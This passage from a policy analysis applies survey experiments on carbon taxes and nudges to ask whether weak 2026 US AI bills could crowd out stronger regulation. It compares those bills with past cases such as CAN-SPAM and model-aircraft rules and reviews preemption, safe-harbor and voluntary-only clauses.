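| Carbon tax, costs stressed, repeated | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax with a retirement nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
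| Carbon tax, order changed | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social Security, order changed | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, policy-school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social Security, policy-school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

("Clear" means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time.)

Support fell in nine of the ten comparisons, although four of the nine drops were small enough that chance could explain each by itself. The researchers estimated the average effect across the environmental experiments at 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. The exception was the retirement nudge, which had no effect on support for the carbon tax. A weak measure reduced support only for a strong measure on the same problem, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two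 policies at once.

Considering the tax first did not lower support for the nudge. Just over half of the policy-school alumni had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, and crowding out also appeared when the researchers looked at that group alone.

In the final experiment, support for the tax fell from 70% to 60% when people decided on the nudge first. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax was 72%. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80%. So people can favor a weak measure and still want a stronger one if they know how little the weak one does.

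Sponsors of the June 2026 AI bills did not always supply that information. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, for example, oversold her bill on AI-generated content, when it could easily have stated that the bill requires no company to label anything.

The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, most participants were online volunteers who received 50 cents, and the researchers measured opinions within a single short survey. No participant faced a campaign by the tax's supporters. In real politics, critics can use a weak measure to argue for a strong one, as Ralph Nader did with the government's softened car standards.

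Related findings are also mixed. Earlier research found that reminding people of energy they had already saved lowered their support for government action on climate change. But we can infer little from that about a program people took no part in.

None of these experiments concerned AI. Researchers could easily run a similar test by describing the CAISI bill to one group but not a second, then asking everyone whether the government should require safety tests before release. A third group could read the same description plus a sentence saying that companies may refuse testing. Without such a test, the size of the effect for AI is a guess, but it is probably close to zero for bills that most voters never hear about. Bills on deepfakes and children's chatbots get far more attention, so they are more likely to satisfy demand for regulation.

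Legislators may be easier to satisfy than voters. Smith quotes Senator John McCain on an anti-spam law: "I'll support it, report it, vote for it, take credit for it". McCain added that he did not think the law would make much difference. A member who has already taken credit for acting on a problem has less to gain from a harder vote on the same subject.

### Whether a stronger measure was available

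A weak law can only crowd out a strong one that had some chance of passing. The expected loss is roughly the strong law's chance of passing, times the fraction of that chance the weak law removes, times the strong law's value. Suppose the weak law removes a fifth of the chance. If the strong bill had a 5% chance, it loses one percentage point, and even a modest law may do enough good to make up for that. If a disaster had just raised the chance to 60%, the bill loses 12 points.

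The calculation differs when the strong rule is already law. Its chance of passing is then 100%, and a federal override removes the whole rule on the matters the override covers. For California, CAN-SPAM is therefore a clear case of a small law displacing a stronger one.

It is much less clear that CAN-SPAM displaced a stronger federal law. None of the nine anti-spam bills that Smith lists from that Congress was an opt-in bill. Six were opt-out bills, and the other three relied on a do-not-email list, a combination of such a list and opt-out, or criminal penalties. Critics may be right that Congress should have required consent in 2003, but no bill that did so was close to passing.

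| Case | Stronger measure | Sign that it was available | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | California's consent rule | Already enacted | Overridden since January 2004 |
| Model aircraft | Registration of hobbyists | The FAA issued the rule in 2015 | Struck down in 2017, restored within seven months |
| Recombinant DNA | A statute covering private laboratories | Bills in both chambers, but support collapsed | Never enacted |

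For bills that never passed, the evidence has to come from votes and from how the people involved behaved. A strong bill could probably have passed if a committee had approved it, enough senators had cosponsored it to end debate, and the president would have signed it. It is more plausible that a weak law blocked the strong bill if the bill's supporters stopped pushing once the weak law passed, or if opponents cited the weak law as a reason to wait. Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council made that argument about car safety in 1966, but Congress ignored him.

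By these standards, the June 2026 bills have little to crowd out in Congress, because the bills on frontier developers' duties had not come to a vote by late September. A serious AI incident could change that quickly, and reluctant members might then pass a small bill instead of a stronger one.

The strong measures that clearly exist are the three state laws on frontier developers, which a federal override could remove.

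### Clauses that signal a risk

Much of this is visible in a bill's wording before the vote. Four kinds of clause are worth reading closely, and each has a counterpart in the AI bills of 2026.

| Clause | Earlier example | In the AI bills of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | CAN-SPAM's override of state email rules | The FRONTIER Act's override of state duties on catastrophic risk |
| Ban on future rules | The 2012 ban on model-aircraft rules | The GUARD Act's limit on the Attorney General's rules |
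| Safe harbor (legal protection for those who meet a condition) | Advertisers may email strangers if they follow CAN-SPAM's terms | The CAISI bill's limit on using companies' information to regulate them |
| "Voluntary only" language | The FAA's optional guidelines of 1981 | Voluntary testing at CAISI, which would have no regulatory power |

The effect of preemption depends mostly on its scope and exceptions. CAN-SPAM let states keep their rules on deception but not on consent, so states that wanted to go further could do so only on deception. A bill that sets a national minimum and lets states add to it does not limit them in this way. The most worrying kind of preemption overrides state rules on a subject that the federal law leaves unregulated, because nothing replaces them.

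A ban on future rules is dangerous mainly when the technology changes. The 2012 clause covered "any rule", and the court refused to read a safety exception into it. The GUARD Act's limit is narrower because it would not affect powers under other laws.

"Voluntary only" language is harmful when it removes powers that agencies already have, as a clause barring every agency from requiring testing would. A clause that gives CAISI no regulatory authority is harmless, because Congress can still give that authority to another agency, or to CAISI later. But voluntary practice can lead to a prohibition on regulation. This happened with model aircraft after 31 years, when defenders of the voluntary practice persuaded Congress to protect it.

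Safe harbors are often worth having, because companies share more when the information cannot harm them. But it matters whether they protect only the report or also the conduct it describes. Unlike Nathaniel Moran's incident-reporting bill, the CAISI bill has no exception for dangerous findings. Adding a similar one should not discourage most companies from taking part.

End dates can limit the damage from any of these clauses. The 2012 aviation act had none for its ban on regulating model aircraft, so hobbyists stayed exempt until Congress repealed the ban. Sponsors in 2026 have put an end date on the testing center's legal protection but apparently not on the FRONTIER Act's override of state law, where it should be. If the override expired after five years, its supporters would have to show that the federal rules were working in order to keep it.
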